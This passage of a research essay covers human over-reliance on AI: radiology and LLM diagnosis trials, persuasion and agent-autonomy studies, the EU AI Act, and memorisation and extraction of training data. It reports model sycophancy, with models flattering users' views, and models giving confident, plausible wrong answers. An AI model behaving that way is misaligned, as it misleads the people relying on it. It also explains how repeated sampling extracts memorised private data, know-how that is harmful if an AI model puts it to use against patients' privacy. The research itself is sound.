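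*Risks of automation in medicine*, a review by Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), summarises the results. The 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms, and the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 50.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

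Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. They were hardly more accurate than the beginners when the suggestion was right.

The experiment did not test the radiologists without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. So it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got wrong anyway, or whether the suggestions helped overall. The suggestions were also wrong nearly a quarter of the time, and under the attention account, people should watch a system that fails that often fairly closely. The radiologists may have looked carefully and still let the suggestions sway them, which would be automation bias without complacency.

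Another trial in the review by Fournel and colleagues did include a baseline: 457 clinicians diagnosed 73% of written cases correctly unaided. Their accuracy rose to 76% with a good model's help and fell to 62% with a biased model's help. Adding explanations of the biased model's output raised accuracy only to 64%. In this trial, the biased model lowered accuracy much more than the good model raised it, and the explanations did little to help clinicians spot the bias.

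To measure complacency, researchers need to know how much people looked as well as what they concluded. Dratsch's group planned to use eye-tracking for this, according to the radiology society RSNA (2023). *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of this kind. Radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the AI was wrong in this way. This fits the definition of complacency much better than a count of wrong ratings does, though a radiologist might also look away sooner because the suggestion had already persuaded her.

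### Endoscopists without their aid

These experiments test doctors while the AI is running. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who were used to an AI aid performed without it. The aid marks possible polyps on the video during an examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

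The study covered four centres in Poland that had introduced such an aid. It compared 1,443 examinations done without the aid, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of about a fifth.

This was an observational study, which did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the aid. Other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do, could have contributed to the drop, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the aid's.

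Even if the aid caused the drop, the doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark something, and kept searching less actively when it was off, rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Retraining would do more for a lost skill than for that habit. To tell the two apart, researchers could test whether the doctors still recognise adenomas in still images, and track where they look during an examination.

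Fournel and colleagues think automation in medicine is likely to cause a loss of skill in the long term, based partly on evidence from aviation. Pilots in simulators became worse at complex decisions as automation increased, and reported that their minds wandered more. These findings make the Polish result more plausible, but a randomised trial would be much stronger evidence.

The flight aids were simple programs, and the medical ones gave a rating, a diagnosis or a mark on a screen. None of these systems could write a report or take on a new task. Complacency and related problems are therefore not new risks of foundation models. Finding out whether people check a general model even less requires studies of people who use language models.

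### Whether operators deserve the blame

Some researchers dislike the field's vocabulary. Alberdi (2009), reviewing why people make mistakes with computer support, argues that the term "over-reliance" suggests a misunderstanding of what causes these mistakes. Managers who blame a careless attitude will respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

The term "complacency" is open to a stronger version of this criticism because it sounds like a character flaw. People have limited attention, and it is reasonable to focus it where problems are likely. Someone who checks a system less after it has been right a thousand times has learned from experience. On this view, missing an occasional error is not evidence of complacency, because even someone following the best possible policy would miss some. Checking everything thoroughly would leave no time for other work.

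The criticism is right about missed errors, but it doesn't defeat the concept. It shows that a charge of complacency needs a standard for how much checking would have been best. A simple one is that a check is worth making if

p × c × H > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, c the chance that the check catches the error, H the harm that the error would do, and k the cost of the check.

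Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile when an uncaught error does more harm than losing 25 minutes of staff time. If the system improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, that threshold rises to 125 minutes. Staff who check letters for mistakes that take an hour to fix can therefore sensibly stop once the system improves. Staff who stop checking X-rays for the same reason are complacent by this standard, because a missed collapsed lung can kill, and that harm is far above either threshold.

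The formula also shows why a rational person may still check less than the stakes warrant. The radiologist saves the two minutes, but any harm falls on the patient. If the hospital judges her by how many X-rays she reads in a day, a ten-second glance may be her best choice even though it is bad for the patient. The hospital that set the target is then more to blame than she is.

The early experiments don't fully meet this standard. Their published results don't include a measure of how bad it was to miss an event, so nobody can calculate how often the participants should have looked at the gauges. The results show that automation made people notice less, but concluding that they noticed too little requires a further judgement. That judgement is easy for the commission errors, since a student could have avoided one by glancing at a gauge on the same screen.

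A hospital can estimate most of what it needs. It can measure p by testing the system on X-rays with known answers. It can measure c by adding X-rays the system has misread to the ordinary queue and counting how many of the errors radiologists catch, provided that someone stops the wrong reports from reaching patients. With 100 of these X-rays, it would know the catch rate to within about nine percentage points. It should plant them sparingly, because frequent errors would make the radiologists more alert than usual and the measured catch rate would be too high. Bainbridge also warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone raises its failure rate artificially.

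If the catch rate turns out to be low, telling radiologists to be more careful probably won't raise it much, judging by the students whom the experimenters told to verify everything. Fournel and colleagues instead favour an arrangement from research on pilots, in which the person does the task and the computer flags any mistakes it detects. The radiologist would read each X-ray before seeing the classifier's score, so she would stay in practice and form an opinion that the score hadn't influenced. But this wouldn't reduce the time she spends on each image, so a hospital that bought the classifier to save time is unlikely to choose it.

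## Whether people rely too much on foundation models

The radiologist can sign a wrong report from the general model, just as she can pass an X-ray that the classifier wrongly left unflagged. Critics of foundation models make a stronger claim, that people accept more errors from these models than they would from a narrower tool that was equally accurate. The argument usually rests on some or all of five premises:

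1. Fluent text makes a model seem competent.
2. People take success at one task as evidence about other tasks.
3. Users get few reliable signs of when the model is likely to be wrong.
4. Models tend to agree with their users.
5. Long outputs cost more to check.

The premise about other tasks depends on a model's range of uses, the other premises depend mostly on its free-form output, and none of the premises depends on its size.

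### Doctors given faulty advice

People accept wrong answers from language models, even when they have training and a professional reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

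Physicians with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The scores are averages over all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. That is twice the gap between good and biased advice in the earlier trial of 457 clinicians, who used a simpler aid. But the two trials used different cases, doctors and errors, so the larger gap may not be due to ChatGPT being a general model. Both groups in the Pakistani trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

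### Reasons that persuade

The best way to test whether fluent text adds to reliance is to give people the same advice with and without it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, where 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health ideas competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Evaluators saw no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons, and made 3,002 decisions in all.

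People with either kind of AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended. This figure compares AI help with none, though people sometimes cite it as the effect of the written reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of a later version of the paper, puts agreement without help at 54%, which is how often people happened to agree with a recommendation they never saw. Agreement was roughly 75% with either kind of help, so most of the effect came from the recommendation alone.

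In an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, if the criterion was a matter of judgement. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

It is less certain whether the reasons made decisions worse, because the versions differ. In the 2025 conference version, recommendations improved screening with or without reasons, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that only the bare recommendations improved decisions in the 2026 revision. With reasons, evaluators rejected more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. The safer conclusion is that adding reasons did not help, since this was true in both versions. "Better" here means closer to the opinion of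 four experts, who may have been wrong about which ideas were promising.

In a *Nature Medicine* study, primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin with an AI's advice, and the AI's explanations sometimes did more harm than good, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

There is also evidence that reasons can help people disagree with a recommendation. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse movements in the earlier version and found that evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds overrode it more often, especially if it came with reasons. Written reasons give a careful reader something to check, but they seem to help less when people are working through many entries quickly, which is also how radiologists often work.

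### Success at one task and trust in another

Someone who can solve a hard equation can nearly always add two numbers. If people expect the same of a language model, they will stop checking its answers to easy questions once it has answered difficult ones.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether such an expectation is safe by studying several families of models. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions where they made no mistakes or where people reliably caught their mistakes. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Schellaert concluded in *Large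 artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, that having users supervise the output "is not the solution".

Those models are long out of date, and their error rates can't be used to judge current ones. The study also didn't test directly whether success at one task changes how people treat the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan came closer to testing this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their beliefs about what a model can do after seeing it answer a question, and used these to predict which questions people would then trust it with. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on those questions than a weaker one, because its successes led people to trust it where it still failed.

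This premise most clearly sets general models apart, since a collapsed-lung classifier does only one task. But it may hold less strongly in practice than in the laboratory. A radiologist who uses the general model every day sees it fail as well as succeed, and might learn which tasks it does badly. She would need feedback to learn this, though, and nobody tells her about the errors she missed.

### Confidence that users can't see

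A language model computes probabilities for its possible answers, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users miss as a result. They showed 301 people exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities.

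The internal probabilities of the three models tested separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's ratings had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The study's design partly explains that overestimate. The group picked questions to cover high and low model confidence evenly, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone used to a chatbot that is mostly right would have guessed too high. People's lack of expertise in the exam subjects might explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the choice of questions doesn't. A radiologist using a model would have the expertise to check its answer against the X-ray.

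In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. Longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

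Asking a model how sure it is gives users only limited help in deciding whether to trust its answer. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a reliable measure of confidence, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

Narrow tools can mislead in this way too. Epic's sepsis model gave every patient a precise-looking score, but it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it only slightly better than the people in this experiment distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Free-form text makes the problem worse because it usually has no score, though developers could display one.

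### Models that agree and models that argue

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic documented it in five AI assistants. They traced it partly to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

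Sycophancy is harmful when a user treats the model as a second opinion. Suppose the radiologist is wrong about one X-ray in ten, and so is a colleague whose errors are unrelated to hers. They will both be wrong about only one X-ray in 100. If she tells the model what she thinks and it simply agrees, she gains no protection against her own errors, and she may feel surer of them. The classifier can't be sycophantic because she can't tell it her opinion.

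Whether flattery makes people trust a model more seems to depend on the topic. In Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed conflicts in their own lives with a chatbot trusted the sycophantic version more. In Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people trusted a sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. This may be because Carro's participants could check the chatbot's answers against facts, while Cheng's had no such way to settle who was right in a quarrel. If so, sycophancy is most dangerous in matters of judgement, such as interpreting ambiguous X-rays.

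Models may also argue back. Randazzo and colleagues (2026) watched more than 70 consultants try to check a model's work. According to State of AI, an online digest, those who pushed hardest were the most likely to end up accepting the original output. The digest calls this the model's default behaviour, but one field study of a GPT-4-class model cannot establish that. Still, users learn little from questioning a model that gives in to every challenge or answers each one with more text.

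Much larger experiments show how persuasive such text can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional canvassers, and many were competing for large cash prizes.

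| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

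The AI's lead came from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A changed political opinion isn't an error, and these models were instructed to persuade, which a hospital's model would not be. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later. The result most relevant to over-reliance is that people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

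### Work too large to check

A general model can produce a 30-page brief or thousands of lines of code, which take far longer to read than a score for a collapsed lung. Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* that people are more willing to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. She cites an experiment in which checking the AI's summary of a passage, with its explanation, was as hard as doing the reading comprehension task unaided, and people mostly accepted the summary.

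Checking a longer output is just as worthwhile, however. If an output is ten times longer and has ten times as many errors, each minute of checking prevents as much harm as before. The difficulty is finding enough time to check it all. If a programmer can review 400 lines of code an hour and an AI agent writes 10,000 lines a day, reviewing each day's code would take 25 hours, so the programmer has to read selectively or slow the agent down.

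Unlike a discharge letter, a program can be checked with automated tests, which take little more effort for a long program than for a short one. Programmers can also read only the parts where a mistake would be serious.

With agents, many users stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for permission before many actions. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving each action in advance. That could be sensible for code they can restore but reckless for a command that deletes patient records, and the figures don't separate low-risk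 actions from high-risk ones.

The best-known examples of people failing to check a model's output are legal filings with invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them $5,000. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of more than 1,000 cases in which courts have dealt with such material. The database can't be used to calculate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It also includes people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case.

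These cases are poor evidence that long outputs take too much work to check. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, and the penalty for a false one can be severe. Lawyers who skip the check are plainly complacent by the standard that compares the effort of a check with the harm it prevents. Fluency is a more likely explanation, because an invented case has a plausible name, court and date. A conventional legal database can return an irrelevant case but doesn't invent one, so lawyers who learned their habits on databases had less reason to check that a case existed.

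### Trusting models too little

Relying on a model is often the right decision. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* distinguishes offloading, in which people use a tool to support their own reasoning, from surrender, in which they adopt its judgement as their own. Even surrender gives good results when the model is much better than the person.

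In some experiments, people would have done better to follow the AI more. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians who could use it gained little of that advantage, perhaps partly because they had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had carefully written the prompt for GPT-4 alone.

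Fact-checkers behaved similarly with a system that gave only a probability that a statement was true. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher says that people sometimes overrode the system even when it was 95% confident. In such cases they did worse than the system would have done alone.

Distrust of machines predates foundation models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. The algorithms gave forecasts without reasons. A chatbot that apologises and explains itself might lose less trust after an error, but the experiments didn't test this.

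The same person can accept too many of an AI's wrong answers and reject too many of its right ones, so these results don't average out to the right amount of trust. We would expect both errors from people who can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Making them more suspicious then reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, of which 40 are wrong, and staff reject 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If a warning raises these figures to 80% and 10%, staff catch four more wrong reports but reject 48 more right ones. That may be worthwhile for X-rays but not for appointment letters.

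### A fair comparison with a narrow tool

Most of these experiments compare using a language model with working unaided, or one way of presenting the model's output with another. They show that people over-rely on language models, and they make it plausible that free-form text and a wide range of uses amplify this. They don't show how much more people rely on a general model than on a classifier, because none of them gives people a general and a narrow tool of equal accuracy for the same task.

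Equal accuracy matters because a system's accuracy affects how carefully people check it. In Dell'Acqua's field experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, discussed in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters judged job applications using algorithms of different quality. Those with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with the worse one. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee a system will cost organisations more as its failures become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A study that compared an excellent general model with a mediocre classifier would therefore not show whether a difference in checking came from the model's generality or its quality.

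A better study could randomly assign radiologists to four groups:

- The first group reads chest X-rays with no aid.
- The second sees a score from a tool described as a collapsed-lung detector.
- The third sees the same findings in a written report, from a tool with the same description.
- The fourth sees the same reports from a tool described as a general model, after a month of using that model successfully for other jobs.

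The researchers would write the tools' findings in advance, so that every tool was right and wrong about the same images. Any difference between the group that sees a score and the group that sees a report from the "detector" would come from the form of the output. Any further difference in the group with the general model would come from that model's range of uses. The main outcome would be the share of wrong findings that radiologists accept. The researchers would also measure the share of right findings that radiologists reject and the time they spend on each image.

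Errors would have to be rare, because frequent errors would make the radiologists unusually alert. At an error rate of 4%, each radiologist would need to read 250 images to encounter ten errors. To distinguish a group that misses 30% of errors from one that misses 45%, the study would need about 30 radiologists per group, assuming that one radiologist's responses to different errors are only weakly related. The study would require about 30,000 readings, which would be expensive but much better than discovering the problem through missed errors in hospitals.

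Two studies have already used parts of this design. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions on their writing, four of them deliberately flawed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the wording of a model's explanations from neutral to extremely persuasive. The most persuasive versions also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so a study of radiologists would need to keep the tone of the reports constant.

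### Remedies and their costs

Showing people how uncertain the model is has improved their judgement of the model more than their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence. People's confidence then tracked the model's accuracy better, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. A warning might help the radiologist more, because she can look elsewhere for a better answer when the model's is doubtful.

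A trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI supports that. They saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case from three other models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other half. A hospital using this warning would have to pay for three more models to assess every case, and the trial can't show whether the physicians needed both parts of the warning.

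Another remedy makes people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested this and other ways of making people think, such as having them wait for the advice. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a supplier that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave those designs out.

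The larger drawback is the time first judgements take. If each one adds 50 seconds to an X-ray, the hospitals' 10,000 X-rays would take about 139 more hours a year. In the earlier invented example, the general model made 400 errors a year. If first judgements cut the share that staff missed from 45% to 30%, staff would catch 60 more errors, each taking about 2.3 hours of a radiologist's time. That is worthwhile to catch a missed collapsed lung but excessive for a misspelt name.

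*Think Before You Accept* applies a similar idea after the advice has appeared. Some students had to write a short justification for accepting or rejecting each of eight suggestions, and others only had to accept or reject each one. A third group could accept all eight at once, as most commercial writing tools allow. A hospital could at least remove the option to accept everything at once without much expense.

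Training is the remedy organisations choose most readily, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Twenty hours of training didn't protect the Pakistani physicians from planted errors, though the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In Skitka's flight experiments, even the best training reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

Developers could also vary how much help the AI gives. Computer scientists at Harvard's engineering school did this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. In tests with more than 1,000 people, their method led to more accurate decisions. Such a system has to learn from many decisions whose right answers are known, and those are easier to collect for one fixed task than for the 20 jobs of a general model.

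### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law will require some protection against over-reliance. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

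These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Awareness is a low standard, given how little warnings and courses have achieved in experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many they do catch. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm each match separately. This is a better safeguard than having two people work side by side, which didn't help Skitka's pairs much.

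The duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which works better for the classifier than for the general model. A supplier that sells a chatbot for office work hasn't designed it for a radiologist's oversight. Under another article, an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. A hospital whose staff start using an office chatbot to read X-rays could therefore become responsible for designing the oversight, possibly before its managers know about the practice.

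## Data ownership and what pretraining does to data

The hospital takes thousands of chest X-rays a year, and the developer of either product may want to train on them. People who object often say that the scans belong to the patients, or that the company will end up owning them. "Ownership" here covers at least five different claims, and no single party holds them all.

### Five claims over one scan

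Property is a right over a thing that the owner can sell and enforce against everyone else. Copyright is the right to stop others copying an original work, such as a novel, but it doesn't cover the facts in the work. Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on information received in confidence, such as what a doctor learns from a patient, without consent or another lawful reason. Privacy rights belong to the person the data describe, whoever holds the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they include rights to see the data, correct them and, in some circumstances, have them erased. Control is the practical power to decide who may use data and for what, with or without legal title.

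| Claim | Who usually holds it over a chest X-ray | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The hospital, in the disk or film but not in the information | Stopping someone from taking the disk |
| Copyright | Often nobody in the image; usually the hospital in the radiologist's written report | Stopping others from copying the wording |
| Confidentiality | The patient, against the hospital and its staff | Objecting to disclosure |
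| Privacy rights | The patient, against anyone who processes the scan | Seeing the scan, and sometimes having it erased |
| Control | The hospital, and any supplier that stores the scan | Deciding in practice who gets a copy |

Legal protection for images varies by country. The US Copyright Office refuses to register X-ray images, for example, while German law gives some protection even to simple photographs.

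Patients don't usually own the information in their medical scans, because most legal systems don't treat personal information as property. In a 1999 English case, the company Source Informatics wanted pharmacists to tell it which drugs each doctor prescribed, without naming the patients. The Court of Appeal held that patients did not own the information on their prescriptions, and that pharmacists did not breach confidentiality by passing it on without patients' names.

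There are good reasons for this rule. Two people can hold the same fact without depriving each other of it, which isn't true of a car. Many facts also concern several people. A patient's genetic test, for example, reveals something about her sister. And an owner can sell property permanently, so a patient who sold a scan for £50 would have no further say in its use, whereas people generally can't sign away their right to see their data or to complain about misuse.

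Supporters of property rights reply that ownership would let patients bargain for a share of the profits, but the share would probably be small. If a developer paid $10 million for the records of a million patients, each patient would get $10. Hanley and colleagues suggest that rules for brain data should move away from ownership and copyright towards stewardship, dignity and collective governance.

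People who say that a company "owns" their data usually mean that the company controls it. That complaint can be justified even if the company has no legal title to the data.

### From one purpose to any purpose

The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with those purposes, though it treats scientific research more leniently. Any training on hospital scans stretches this rule, because doctors took the X-rays to treat patients. But the developer of the classifier can at least state the new purpose, so the hospital can explain it to patients and an ethics committee can decide whether detecting collapsed lungs justifies using the scans.

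The developer of a general model can't list all the purposes its training data will serve, because nobody has thought of some of them yet. Repurposing data is an old practice, and foundation models amplify it through their range of uses.

Pretraining also merges sources that came with different rules. Hanley and colleagues describe developers who combine decades-old clinical archives with recordings from commercial devices. Suppose one archive allows only academic research, a second allows any use, and a third lets participants withdraw. A model trained on all three meets every condition only if it is used solely for academic research and its developer can remove the data of participants who withdraw. The developer could apply each archive's rules separately if the data stayed in separate databases, but after training nobody can identify which weights came from the research-only archive.

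The hospital also has less control over its data once training has absorbed it into a model's weights. The hospital can demand that a developer return a borrowed database, but not what the model learned from it, and anyone who copies the weights copies that too. How much this matters depends on whether the weights hold only general patterns, such as what a collapsed lung looks like, or also particular patients' records.

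### Memorisation and extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store that piece in some form. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces the piece in its output. A model can't reproduce text from its training data that it hasn't memorised, but it may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

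Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). General knowledge of language helps it predict most text, but it can predict a phone number well only by memorising it.

The standard test takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The probability that it does so is

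p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after the first, and so on. These products shrink fast. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only about 0.5% of the time. A value of p well above zero is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

Many tests for memorisation make only one attempt, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show why this misses memorised text. In one example, the most likely token was correct 36 times in a row, but the next correct token was only the second most likely, so the single attempt departed from the passage and never returned to it. When the model instead picked at random among likely tokens,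 as chatbots commonly do, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

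A correct output is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can recognise it as correct. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone can test a credit card number elsewhere. But a stranger who gets 1,000 different diagnoses for the same patient may be unable to tell which is true.

### How long a match has to be

Short matches prove little, since any competent model will sometimes write a phrase like "two cups on the table" without copying it. Cooper says the usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

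The minimum match length matters because people want to use these results in court. Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some copyrighted books. According to Cooper, it counted every match of five or more consecutive words, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the text the model was supposed to recall. For a book of 300 excerpts, the procedure produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. With that much output, some matches would be coincidences, and others could have come from the summaries.

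Cooper, who has helped develop other measures of memorisation, accepts that the longest matches in the paper are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text, but objects to the headline percentages. The objection seems sound, because the paper lacked the obvious control of running the same procedure on books the model had never seen.

Tests that look only for exact matches can also miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured a zero chance that a model would reproduce one passage exactly, but an 86% chance that it would produce a version within five small edits. A near-exact copy can still violate privacy, for example by revealing a patient's HIV diagnosis with one word changed.

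### Size, repetition and prompt length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a classic study, tested four models from one family, with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on text from their training data. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages researchers could extract by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they appeared more often in the training data or when the prompt included more of the original text. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450.

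Larger models also predict unfamiliar text better, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether this explained the result by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on them. Memorisation therefore accounted for most of the matches.

The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The models are also old and small by today's standards, but later work supports the pattern. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, list more than half a dozen studies in which memorisation grew with model size. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that training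 on more data reduces memorisation, which partly offsets the effect of model size when developers increase both.

Repetition is the easiest of the three factors for a developer to change. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on the data with duplicates removed. Repetition is a particular problem for hospitals because doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the same sentence about a patient may appear in dozens of notes.

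### Whole books from open models

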